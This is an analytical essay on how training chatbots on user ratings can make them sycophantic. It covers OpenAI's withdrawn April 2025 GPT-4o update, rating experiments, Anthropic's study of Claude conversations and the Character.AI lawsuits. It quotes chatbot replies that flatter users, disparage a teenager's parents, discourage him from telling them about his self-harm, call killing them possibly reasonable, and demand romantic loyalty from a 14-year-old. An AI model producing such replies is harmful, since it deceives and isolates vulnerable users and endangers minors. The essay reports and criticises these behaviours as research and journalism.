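In OpenAI's early assessment, each change in the update, not only the use of ratings, may have played a part. OpenAI also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a simpler diagnosis in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

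This is the best evidence from a deployed general assistant that ratings can change a chatbot's character, partly because the company had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing cause. But several things changed at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of ratings. OpenAI could probably isolate it, because if it tested the thumbs-up reward separately, as it describes, it must have had a version with that change and few others. It has told the public only that each change looked beneficial by itself in those tests.

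ChatGPT's behavior after the update was also broader than the four behaviors that could crowd out other support. OpenAI described it as "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". When one user asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most moral people ever to live, ChatGPT answered that the user might be closer to that than they realized. A chatbot that fuels anger will probably side with a user who is angry at his mother. But neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions friends, family or referrals to clinicians, although the longer one lists emotional over-reliance among its concerns.

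### Good test results and uneasy testers

Before release, OpenAI tested the update on sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though the company also checked answers about suicide and health. It had no release test for sycophancy, although Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022.

OpenAI then gave a few candidate versions to a small number of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that a version known internally as HH stood out. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

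OpenAI had trained the model partly to win good ratings from users, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were then among the measures in these user trials. A trial like this can show whether training pleased people, but not whether pleasing them was the wrong goal. Harm to a small minority would also be hard to detect. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 15 people in a trial of 10,000.

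Model Behavior, the group responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried out the new version by hand and thought it felt off. Accounts differ on how clearly its members said why. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. But if the people who made the decision to release it knew about the discussion, the release was less of an oversight than OpenAI's account suggests.

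OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the update because users in the trial had liked it. It later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Over the weekend, users complained that ChatGPT praised them excessively, and some posted ridiculous examples. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The update was live for five days at most.

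People in the trial liked a version that many others hated within two days. One possible reason is that each rater saw only the compliments they received, and flattery is easier to recognize when strangers post the same compliments they got for bad business ideas. The most vocal users may also have had different tastes from everyone else, in which case the average user might have kept giving the update good ratings.

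### The update's dates and the two deaths

Lawsuits against OpenAI quote conversations between ChatGPT and people who later died, including Adam Raine, a California teenager, and Zane Shamblin. The April update doesn't explain those conversations, because the dates don't match.

| Period in 2025 | Default model in ChatGPT | Death |
|---|---|---|
| Late March to April 24 | GPT-4o, March version | Adam Raine, April 11 |
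| April 25 to April 28 | GPT-4o, April update | |
| April 29 to August | GPT-4o, March version again, perhaps with later changes | Zane Shamblin, July |
| From August | GPT-5 | |

Raine died 13 days before the rollout began, so the updated model can't have produced any of the replies he received. Shamblin died more than two months after OpenAI withdrew the update. He could have received replies from the updated model for a few days at most, and none in his last weeks.

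After users complained about the April update to ChatGPT, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that "the last couple of" updates had made it too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version, which OpenAI returned to after the complaints. The company didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in math, science and coding. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima reprinted in 2026, also reports that GPT-4o remained sycophantic after the rollback.

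Some users had also become strongly attached to ChatGPT before the April update. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who felt that the chatbot understood them as no person ever had. The emails suggest that the problem predated the update, though they don't prove that the chatbot had claimed to understand users this well or that these users had stopped talking to other people.

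If training on user preferences contributed to the conversations in the two lawsuits, it must have done so almost entirely through other versions of GPT-4o. But this training may have had little to do with those conversations. After Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, which could also happen to a model trained without any ratings.

### User preferences in earlier and later versions

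OpenAI has said little about how it used ratings in the rest of GPT-4o's training, and its two accounts are hard to reconcile. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a regular part of how it teaches its models. In the longer account, it says the April update added a reward based on this feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, took this to mean the company had never used such a reward before, and thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky. Perhaps OpenAI had used ratings differently before, such as to choose training examples, as Meta's engineers did.

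Besides collecting thumbs-up ratings, ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers to a question and asks which is better. People involved in the training told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had collected millions of these choices and used them to train updates to GPT-4o, according to the article in To Vima.

The blogger ziyunli posted extracts from an earlier article in the same newspaper, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). According to these extracts, OpenAI calls the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization", and ChatGPT shows the comparisons millions of times a day. Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on these signals hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. But users liked the model so much that engineers kept using the signals in later updates, even though some employees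 had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

A choice between two answers has the same weakness as a thumbs-up, because users make it before they know how either piece of advice would turn out. If the newspaper's sources are right, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on judgments like this both before and after the April update, and those judgments probably helped train the versions that Raine and Shamblin used.

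That makes ratings a plausible cause of what is in the logs, but this is far from proven. The sources are anonymous, and they don't say how much weight these signals had in any particular version or claim that the signals made ChatGPT more likely to discourage contact with friends or family. A model can also become more popular because it is funnier or stops lecturing people.

OpenAI's internal records could settle some of this, and public officials are now asking for them. In June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company for documents on several subjects, including how it keeps users engaged and its models' tendency to flatter, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states allege the company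 was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency, and that they cite sycophancy as evidence. OpenAI has described its aim as "healthy engagement", and told the New York Times that it tracks whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful to them.

### GPT-4o's retirement and the protests

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the group Common Sense Media compared the two and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Many users disliked GPT-5 because they found it cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

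In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. So OpenAI was under commercial pressure to make ChatGPT more appealing only two months after making it less flattering.

OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Some business and education customers kept it until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The company publicly explained that newer models now had the qualities people liked, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimated this at about 100,000 people, while the Wall Street Journal reported that it could be hundreds of thousands. In internal meetings,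 officials also said they had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm, according to people briefed on the decision.

More than 20,000 people signed petitions against GPT-4o's retirement or related decisions. One user wrote on X that other models only said "I love you", whereas GPT-4o "understood". Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. If his account is right, the model led at least one person back toward his family. Some users who rated it highly may not have been harmed, and its warmth may not always have come at the expense of other people.

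OpenAI hasn't promised to stop using ratings. After the April update, it said it would change how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It also said it would block a release over bad behavior even if user trials looked good. Altman still referred to user signals in a December 2025 memo to employees, according to extracts from Schechner and colleagues' article.

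In the retirement notice, OpenAI wrote that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. This might mean the company trained on their ratings, or only that it listened to their complaints and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Either way, the feedback came from paying subscribers who wanted the model back, and someone who had quit ChatGPT because it was damaging their marriage would have had little reason to send any.

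## How people rate replies that take their side

The case against ratings depends on whether real people prefer approving replies, as the example of the student and her Friday dinner assumed. Researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon tested this by asking people to rate chatbots that supported or criticized them in a quarrel. Anthropic has looked at the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users gave different kinds of conversations with its chatbot, Claude.

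### How often chatbots endorse what users did

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with human advisers by counting how often replies explicitly endorsed something the user had done or planned to do. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o, one each from Google and Anthropic, and seven that anyone can download. They were tested between March and August 2025, so all are old by now. A chatbot can endorse a user's action while contradicting the user, for example by giving someone who thinks they did something wrong the flattering answer that they didn't.

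Reddit users and professional columnists endorsed the person's action in 39% of their answers to 3,027 requests for everyday advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in the *Science* version of their paper that the models' rate was 48% higher. This probably means 48 percentage points higher, or about 87%, because the charts show each model's distance from the 39% baseline. The wording could also mean a relative increase, to about 58%. The rate excludes replies that were neutral or endorsed the action only by implication, which left 885 replies for the median model. The team found the same pattern when it counted the excluded replies too.

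The team also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. A model that guessed at random would side with the writer half the time too, so to tell flattery from poor judgment, we'd also need to know how often the models blamed writers whom the forum had cleared.

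The Decoder describes an example from the study in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. The top human answer explained that visitors are supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

### Three experiments on quarrels

Cheng and colleagues then tested whether this kind of support changes what people intend to do. In two experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum, including one with extended family and one between a parent and child. They read either GPT-4o's original reply, which took that person's side, or a rewritten one that followed the forum's verdict.

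In the remaining experiment, participants recalled a conflict of their own, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and another to treat them as the opposite.

Afterward, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize, to do something to improve the situation, and to change something about themselves. The researchers combined the last three ratings into one score for repair. The table shows how people who got the flattering version differed from those who got the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

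| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effect on repair was a third as large in the live chat as in the experiment on tone. People know more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's, so it makes sense that a chatbot would move them less. But the live-chat effect, half a point, is still large for one short conversation. Participants who imagined a quarrel also wrote a message to the other person. The team reports that 75% of those who got the critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got the flattering one.

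People rated the quality of the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher, and in the live chat they said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions. They also trusted its ability and its morals more.

However, the preference was mild. In the live chat, quality ratings differed by 0.46 points, which implies that people still gave the critical chatbot about 5 out of 7. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap is about 0.08. With the same starting share of 5% and β of 0.05 as in the student example, training on that gap would raise the share of flattering replies to about 20%, rather than 74%.

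The experiments also compared two extremes, a chatbot that approved of the user's conduct and one that treated it as morally unacceptable. The second is very different from the better reply to the student, which sympathized with her and asked whether she wanted to find out what had happened. People might like that reply as much as the approving one. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, and note that people often took neutral replies as approval. So we also can't tell how much of the gap in repair came from flattery making people less willing to apologize, and how much from criticism making them more willing.

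The findings have other, more ordinary limits. The participants were English speakers in the United States, and each had one exchange or conversation. The researchers measured intentions right afterward and didn't check whether anyone later apologized. Repair also isn't always the right outcome. The man whose mother hits him shouldn't become more willing to apologize to her, though the researchers deliberately used milder conflicts than that.

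### Why people don't notice

Participants who got the flattering version of the chatbot often called it "objective", "fair" or "honest", and those who got the critical version described theirs that way at about the same rate. In the experiment on labels, flattery had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective.

The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Someone reading such a reply sees no sign that anything is missing, because the reply is based only on their own account of the quarrel.

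People who were told that an AI wrote the reply trusted it less than an identical reply they believed came from a person, but it changed their intentions just as much. A neutral, machine-like tone made no difference to their intentions either. So a company probably wouldn't make users more willing to apologize by adding a label or making its chatbot less friendly.

Some users later realize that a reply took their side too readily. Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, studied Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025. When one user asked about a conflict with a colleague, ChatGPT validated every suspicion and praised the user's bravery for raising the matter. The user later decided that they had read too much into things and that the advice would have made the conflict worse. The researchers searched for posts with words related to flattery, so the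 study can't show how often this happens or how many users never realize it.

People also like chatbots for reasons unrelated to whose side the chatbot takes. For *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) interviewed 24 people who regularly used chatbots for emotional support and collected their diaries and chat transcripts. All 24 mentioned convenience, such as getting an answer when nobody else was awake. The chatbots' positive, personal language also seemed to build trust and make people more likely to forget they were talking to a machine. A thumbs-up from one of these users could reflect that convenience or trust.

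### Ratings in real Claude conversations

In Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations that users had with Claude outside an experiment, from December 12 to 19, 2025. They looked for conversations that could "disempower" users by leading them to believe something false, adopt the chatbot's moral judgments in place of their own, or let it decide how to act in matters that depend on their values.

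The researchers didn't read the conversations, except any they had permission to view. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each kind of risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe, and described what had happened. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarized each group without quoting anyone.

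The team compared some of the ratings with human judgments, and over 95% were within one level. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases. The screening step also missed about a tenth of the moderate and severe conversations.

A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer still. But the rate depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% in software development. Software development made up about 40% of all use, so a company's overall rate would largely reflect programmers' conversations.

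In some of the flagged conversations, Claude appeared to take the user's side against someone close to them. In one group, users repeatedly asked whether they were wrong or whether their partner was manipulating them. Claude labeled partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and gave advice such as "block them". Some users acted on this and ended relationships.

But the 8% includes more than bad advice about partners. It also counts people who had Claude write all their messages to someone they were dating. And the classifier could flag a correct verdict, because it checked whether Claude had judged the partner instead of helping the user decide. Some of those partners may have been abusive, in which case "you must leave" could have been the best advice the user got.

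The findings on reliance are more relevant to crowding out. Sharma and colleagues examined 3,850 conversations in which users seemed to depend on Claude to a moderate or severe degree. Most of these users had some other support, but it had gaps, and about a quarter had none left or had rejected it. Some told Claude that it was the only one who understood them, which is different from Claude claiming this itself. In the severe cases, some users avoided other support even though Claude had recommended it. In other groups of conversations, Claude agreed with people who believed that they were under surveillance or were prophets, and it rarely or never suggested seeing a professional.

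A single conversation can't show whether these users were already alone when they turned to Claude.

To find out what users thought of such conversations, the team examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average for all three kinds of risk. This also held within each subject area, so the difference isn't just because people who ask about relationships give higher ratings than programmers.

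Users give a chatbot lower ratings for harm only if they notice the harm before they rate. In conversations where harm seemed to have already happened, users who had come to believe something false and showed no sign of doubting it gave better ratings than average. Users who had acted against their own values on Claude's advice or moral judgments, and who often said they regretted it, gave much worse ratings than average.

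Each of these ratings applied to a whole conversation, so a user might have liked the first half but not the part with the risk. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. Users also chose whether to rate at all, and those who did may have been more pleased, annoyed or attached than those who didn't.

Neither study measured whether people like referrals. OpenAI found no meaningful preference in everyday chats between replies with and without its "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognize risks that become clear only over time. This is only mildly reassuring, because a safety summary should rarely change an everyday chat. The relevant ratings would come from someone in distress who wanted to keep talking and was given a crisis line number instead.

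### How common attachment and side-taking are

The widest estimate of how many users may be becoming too attached comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reports possible signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15% of users active in a given week and 0.03% of messages. These signs include an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Platformer put the number at 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but gives no new rate. At the old rate, that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

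Estimates of something this rare are sensitive to small errors, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose 0.05% of users are over-attached. If a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it will flag about 0.15% of all users, and about two-thirds of those flags will be mistakes. The classifier could also miss many real cases, which would make the estimate too low.

It's also unclear what counts as attachment. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. People can form bonds that mean a lot to them, but the reviewers concluded that the studies don't show attachment in the psychological sense, or a distinct addiction. OpenAI's 0.15% is best read as the share of users whose messages contain certain warning signs.

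The companies report large improvements in how the chatbot behaves toward these users. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, OpenAI's automated graders rated 97% of GPT-5's replies acceptable after an October 2025 update, up from 50% for the August version. In one sample reply to a user who prefers AI to people, ChatGPT says it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them".

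Clinicians saw a smaller gain. They reviewed 507 replies and found 42% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. The comparisons differ, but GPT-4o was the older and more flattering model, so one might have expected a larger drop. Across OpenAI's mental health tests, the clinicians also agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from two people flipping coins. OpenAI chose hard cases, so neither result shows how often ChatGPT fails in normal use.

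Anthropic measured how often Claude is sycophantic in normal use. It sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and selected those in which people wanted personal guidance. It then used an automatic classifier to assess whether Claude was willing to push back, hold its position, speak frankly and praise ideas only as much as they deserved. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026).

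| Measure | Rate | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | Users active in a week | OpenAI |
| Same signs in ChatGPT messages | 0.03% | All messages | OpenAI |
| Severe risk of false beliefs | 0.076% | All Claude conversations | Sharma and colleagues |
| Moderate or severe risk of any kind | About 8% | Claude conversations on relationships and lifestyle | Sharma and colleagues |
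| Sycophancy | 25% | Claude conversations seeking guidance on relationships | Anthropic, quoted by Willison |

The rates differ so much mainly because they are shares of different groups of conversations. According to the University of Michigan, about 6% of the conversations in Anthropic's sample sought personal advice, and 12% of those were about relationships. So relationship guidance made up about 0.7% of Claude conversations, and sycophantic relationship guidance about 0.18%.

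Interpersonal advice probably makes up a much larger share of conversations with ChatGPT than with Claude. Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, summarizes a New York Times report on a document an OpenAI employee gave the newspaper. About 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, and nearly half of those concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. That is about 7% of all conversations, or ten times Claude's share, though the two companies may define advice differently. OpenAI's researchers also warned that ChatGPT's relationship advice can inflame emotions instead of resolving them.

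The companies wrote these definitions, built the classifiers and chose which results to publish, and Anthropic used Claude to judge Claude. The results may still be right, and several are unflattering, but an outside test is a useful check. One such test, INTIMA, uses messages about AI companionship. Kaffee and colleagues found that all four models they tested encouraged companionship much more often than they set boundaries. But every message in INTIMA invites a companion-like reply, so its rates don't apply to ordinary use. The models also predate OpenAI's October update.

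### From a preference to a trained habit

If users prefer replies that take their side, that preference can change a chatbot only if a company uses their ratings in training. Cheng and colleagues think this has "likely already" happened. But they tested finished models, so they can't say whether those models became sycophantic through ratings or by imitating human writing.

Sharma and colleagues looked for this link directly. They used a preference model (also called a reward model) trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts meant to elicit disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to select the best reply to each prompt.

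The share of disempowering replies stayed about the same however many replies the preference model had to choose from. Since 30% of replies were disempowering to begin with, a set of 32 would almost certainly include at least one. If the preference model had always favored such replies, one would have won nearly every time. The model didn't favor disempowering replies as users did in their thumbs-up ratings, but it didn't select against them either.

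This suggests that a company can collect ratings that favor risky replies and still build a reward that doesn't. It's weaker evidence that the reward was safe, because the average could stay level even if the reward favored disempowering replies in some conversations and disfavored them in others. Williams and colleagues' chatbot came to harm a few users in this way while treating the rest well. The model that graded the replies also sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference.

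Developers can also train models to take users' sides less often. Anthropic prepared training data on personal guidance for Claude Opus 4.7 and found half as much sycophancy in its relationship guidance as in Opus 4.6's. Sycophancy also fell in other subjects.

The experiment by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to connecting the two steps. Training on real ratings made their model more sycophantic, but they didn't test what it said about users' friends or relatives. Anthropic already has hundreds of thousands of rated conversations and a classifier for sycophancy in relationship guidance. It could train two copies of a model, only one of them on the ratings, and count how often each tells users to block someone.

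## Siding with a teenager against parents: the Character.AI suits

Ratings and classifiers can measure how often chatbots take sides, but not what happens in a family afterward. Two lawsuits against Character.AI, a companion chatbot app, give more detail, though only from the parents. Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In A.F. v. Character Technologies, which two Texas families filed that December, a mother alleged that the app's characters had turned her teenage son against her. Both cases settled, and no court decided whether the chatbots had harmed either boy.

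### The quarrel over screen time

*Complaint for Strict Liability* (2024), which opened the Texas case, refers to the boy as J.F. He was 15 when he downloaded the app, in about April 2023, and 17 when his mother sued. She discovered the app in November 2023, so he was 15 or 16 at the time of the chats she found then.

J.F. is autistic and was studying at home. His parents didn't allow social media, limited his screen time, and set his phone to block any app that Apple rated above 12+. Character.AI had a 12+ rating until July 2024, so he could download it without asking them.

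He told the characters that his parents were somewhat overprotective and complained about the screen limits and losing his phone at night. The limit was two hours of free time a day according to the legal complaint, but six hours of screen time according to a press report on the screenshots, *Google-Backed AI Startup Tested Dangerous Chatbots on Children, Lawsuit Alleges*.

His mother alleges that he changed within months. He almost stopped talking, hid in his room, lost 20 pounds, and had panic attacks when he tried to leave the house. He told his parents every day that they were ruining his life, threatened to report them for child abuse, and tried to run away. When his mother took his phone in September 2023, he pushed her. When she took it again in late October, he punched, kicked and bit her. A psychologist and other therapists couldn't explain what was wrong. About a week later, she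 took the phone while he slept and found he had been urging a younger sibling to download Character.AI, including a screenshot of a chat that was negative about their parents.

If this account is accurate, J.F. lost much of his other support in about half a year. He also stopped going to church, where he had attended youth activities on Wednesdays. But the timing doesn't show that the app caused the loss. Unhappiness might lead a teenager both to complain more to a chatbot and to quarrel more at home. The worst violence came when his mother took his phone, and it could have come from anger at losing the device or from hostility he had picked up from the characters.

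J.F.'s request that fall to go back to public school also fits the isolation story poorly, because a boy who wanted only his chatbots would be unlikely to make it. His parents refused because they thought he might be dangerous to other people there, and the refusal gave him another grievance.

By the time of the lawsuit, his parents had kept him off every device they knew he could use the app on, but he still refused to join his family at church or anywhere else. The characters may have had a lasting effect, or something else may also have been keeping him away.

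### From sympathy to retaliation

J.F.'s parents saved only a fraction of his chats, and their lawyers chose which ones to quote. The replies came from several characters and most are undated, so they can't show a single conversation getting steadily worse. They differ a great deal in how strongly they side with J.F. against his parents.

The mildest replies accept J.F.'s side of the story. When he wrote that his parents "tend to be overprotective to a degree", a character replied that they were "way too protective and won't let you grow up". The reply dropped his qualifiers, which had left some room for his parents' point of view. The character could have answered, "It's hard when someone else sets all the rules. Which one bothers you most, and have they told you why they have it?" That would have taken his irritation seriously without judging his parents, about whom the chatbot had no information.

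Another character described his parents taking his phone at night as "basically punishing you for not being able to sleep". A parent might take a phone at night because a child isn't sleeping. A reply such as "Lying awake with nothing to do is miserable. Do they know how badly you're sleeping?" would have been just as sympathetic and given him a reason to talk to his parents.

Other replies blamed the parents. J.F.'s mother had encouraged him to take up drawing and offered to buy an electric sharpener, but forgot it when she went to the store. When he complained, a character called Astolfo compared this to an attempt by his parents to "kill your hobbies" and leave him without any joy, and added that this would fit their pattern of neglect. The character treated a forgotten errand as if it were deliberate. It could have said, "That's annoying when you were ready to draw. Could you remind her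 before she next goes out?"

Several other characters judged his parents similarly. One called them "weird and controlling", and another wrote that they didn't deserve to have children. A character presenting itself as a psychologist replied that it was almost as if they had stolen his childhood. That reply is particularly troubling because a teenager might take it for a professional opinion.

The clearest example of a character steering J.F. away from other support came after he had begun to harm himself. He told the character that he planned to show his parents the injuries so they could help him. It answered that his parents didn't "sound like the type of people to care", and J.F. wrote, "You're right." His mother alleges that this reply talked him out of telling them. His answer supports her claim, although he might have decided against it anyway.

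The chatbot could have helped the boy without knowing whether his parents were loving or cruel. For example, it could have said, "I'm really glad you want to show them. Shall we work out how you'd start? If you don't feel safe telling them, is there a doctor or relative you'd tell instead?"

The characters weren't consistent. The complaint acknowledges that one of them asked J.F. to promise not to hurt himself again and to "call a hotline or something" first. That is a referral, if a clumsy one. (A failure to refer is central to the Peralta case, another suit against the company.)

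In the most extreme replies, characters sympathized with retaliation. A character modeled on the singer Billie Eilish called J.F. a "spoiled kid" for putting up with his parents and kept telling him to "just do something about it". By itself, that could mean arguing with them. In another chat, a character suggested that his parents hated him and didn't deserve forgiveness.

The lawsuit became known mainly for the chatbot's reply to J.F. about killing his parents. The plaintiffs' lawyers write in their introduction that the app informed him that murdering them "was a reasonable response" to the screen limits, but they later write that it suggested killing them "might be" one. The press report says the chatbot insinuated that they deserved to die. None of these versions is an instruction to kill anyone, but even the weakest is a terrible thing to write to an angry boy who might already have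 been hitting his mother.

The character could have replied, "You sound furious. Are you thinking about hurting them? If you are, leave the room and call someone right now. If they're hurting you, a doctor or a child-protection worker can step in." It could have said this without hearing the parents' side. Strict rules don't justify violence, and if J.F. was right that his parents were abusing him, he needed an adult who could check and protect him.

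Between the insults, the characters told J.F. that they adored him. His mother alleges that they convinced him that only they loved him. In the messages her lawyers quote in the text of the complaint, the characters declare their love or disparage his parents, but they never say outright that only they love him.

### Sewell Setzer and a promise of loyalty

Garcia's case is more about attachment than taking sides. The fullest official summary is the *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, which treats her allegations as true, as the law requires at that stage. The judge quoted three of Sewell's conversations, and none mentions his parents.

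Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen. In one conversation, he wrote that his world was cruel and he was meaningless in it, but that he would keep living so they could be together. The character asked for a promise, and he answered that he would do anything. It then asked him to "stay loyal to me" and not to entertain the "romantic or sexual interests of other women".

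The character demanded exclusive attachment only in romance, and didn't ask him to give up his friends or stop confiding in his mother. But it asked a 14-year-old to turn down other girls for the sake of a program, moments after he had written that he felt meaningless. The chatbot could have dropped the role for a few sentences: "I'm a character in a story, so I can't be with you. What you just told me matters, and someone who can be with you should hear it. Who's at home tonight?"

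Garcia alleges that Sewell became addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his bedroom and quit the junior varsity basketball team. In an undated journal entry, he wrote that he couldn't go a single day without the character and felt as if he had fallen in love. The entry is stronger evidence of attachment than a chat log, because he wrote it outside the app, where he had no role to play. But it doesn't show whether the attachment pulled him away from other people or whether he turned to the character because he was already unhappy.

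Sewell still had professional help. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. But the therapist didn't know about Character.AI and blamed social media.

In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) accused the makers of such chatbots of intentionally designing them to hook children by making them more sycophantic and encouraging long conversations. Readers of her son's logs can see what the character wrote, but they can't tell from the logs why the company's model wrote it.

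### Role-play, instructions and training

The simplest explanation for the loyalty scene is that the model was generating fiction. Sewell was writing as Daenero to a fictional queen, and jealous lovers are common in fiction. Character.AI co-founder Noam Shazeer made a similar comparison in a16z's interview *Universally Accessible Intelligence*, asking what standard people hold a comic book to. Unlike a comic book, though, a chatbot can answer its reader by name. According to the Texas families, the company also advertised "AIs that feel alive". Garcia's original filing, *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024), alleges that developers deliberately give their systems human qualities to blur the line between fiction and reality.

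Role-play explains J.F.'s chats less well. He was describing a real sharpener and a real bedtime rule, and the characters responded with opinions about his real parents. The character that called them "weird and controlling" was a crewmate from the video game *Among Us*, a role that offers no obvious reason to comment on anyone's parents.

The users who created the characters may also share some of the responsibility, since their instructions could account for some of the hostility. Anyone could create a character on the app by giving it a name, a description of up to 500 characters, a greeting and a longer "definition", which often contained sample dialogue. The crudest insult about J.F.'s mother came from a character named Bully Xiao, whose author presumably intended it to be hostile.

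The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that such instructions had little effect, and they cite tests from June 2024. A tester created a character who "would never kiss or be sexual with anyone", and it kissed the tester after a few exchanges. A second character had instructions never to tell stories but told one as soon as the tester asked. A third, called Clean Talker, was supposed never to swear but supplied a list of curse words on request. In a new chat, it expressed reluctance before supplying some.

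These tests show the model sometimes ignored the author's instructions for a character. Three selected examples can't show how often this happened, and Clean Talker's initial reluctance suggests the instructions had some influence. In two of the tests, the model broke the author's rule because the user asked it to. A model that complies this easily might also agree with J.F. about his parents, whatever the characters' authors had written.

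Several very different characters took J.F.'s side, which also suggests that the habit came from the underlying model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a personality trained into a model is more robust than one added through instructions, so a habit that many characters share is more likely to come from training. But J.F. chose which characters to talk to, and the lawyers chose which replies to quote, so characters that defended his parents may have been left out.

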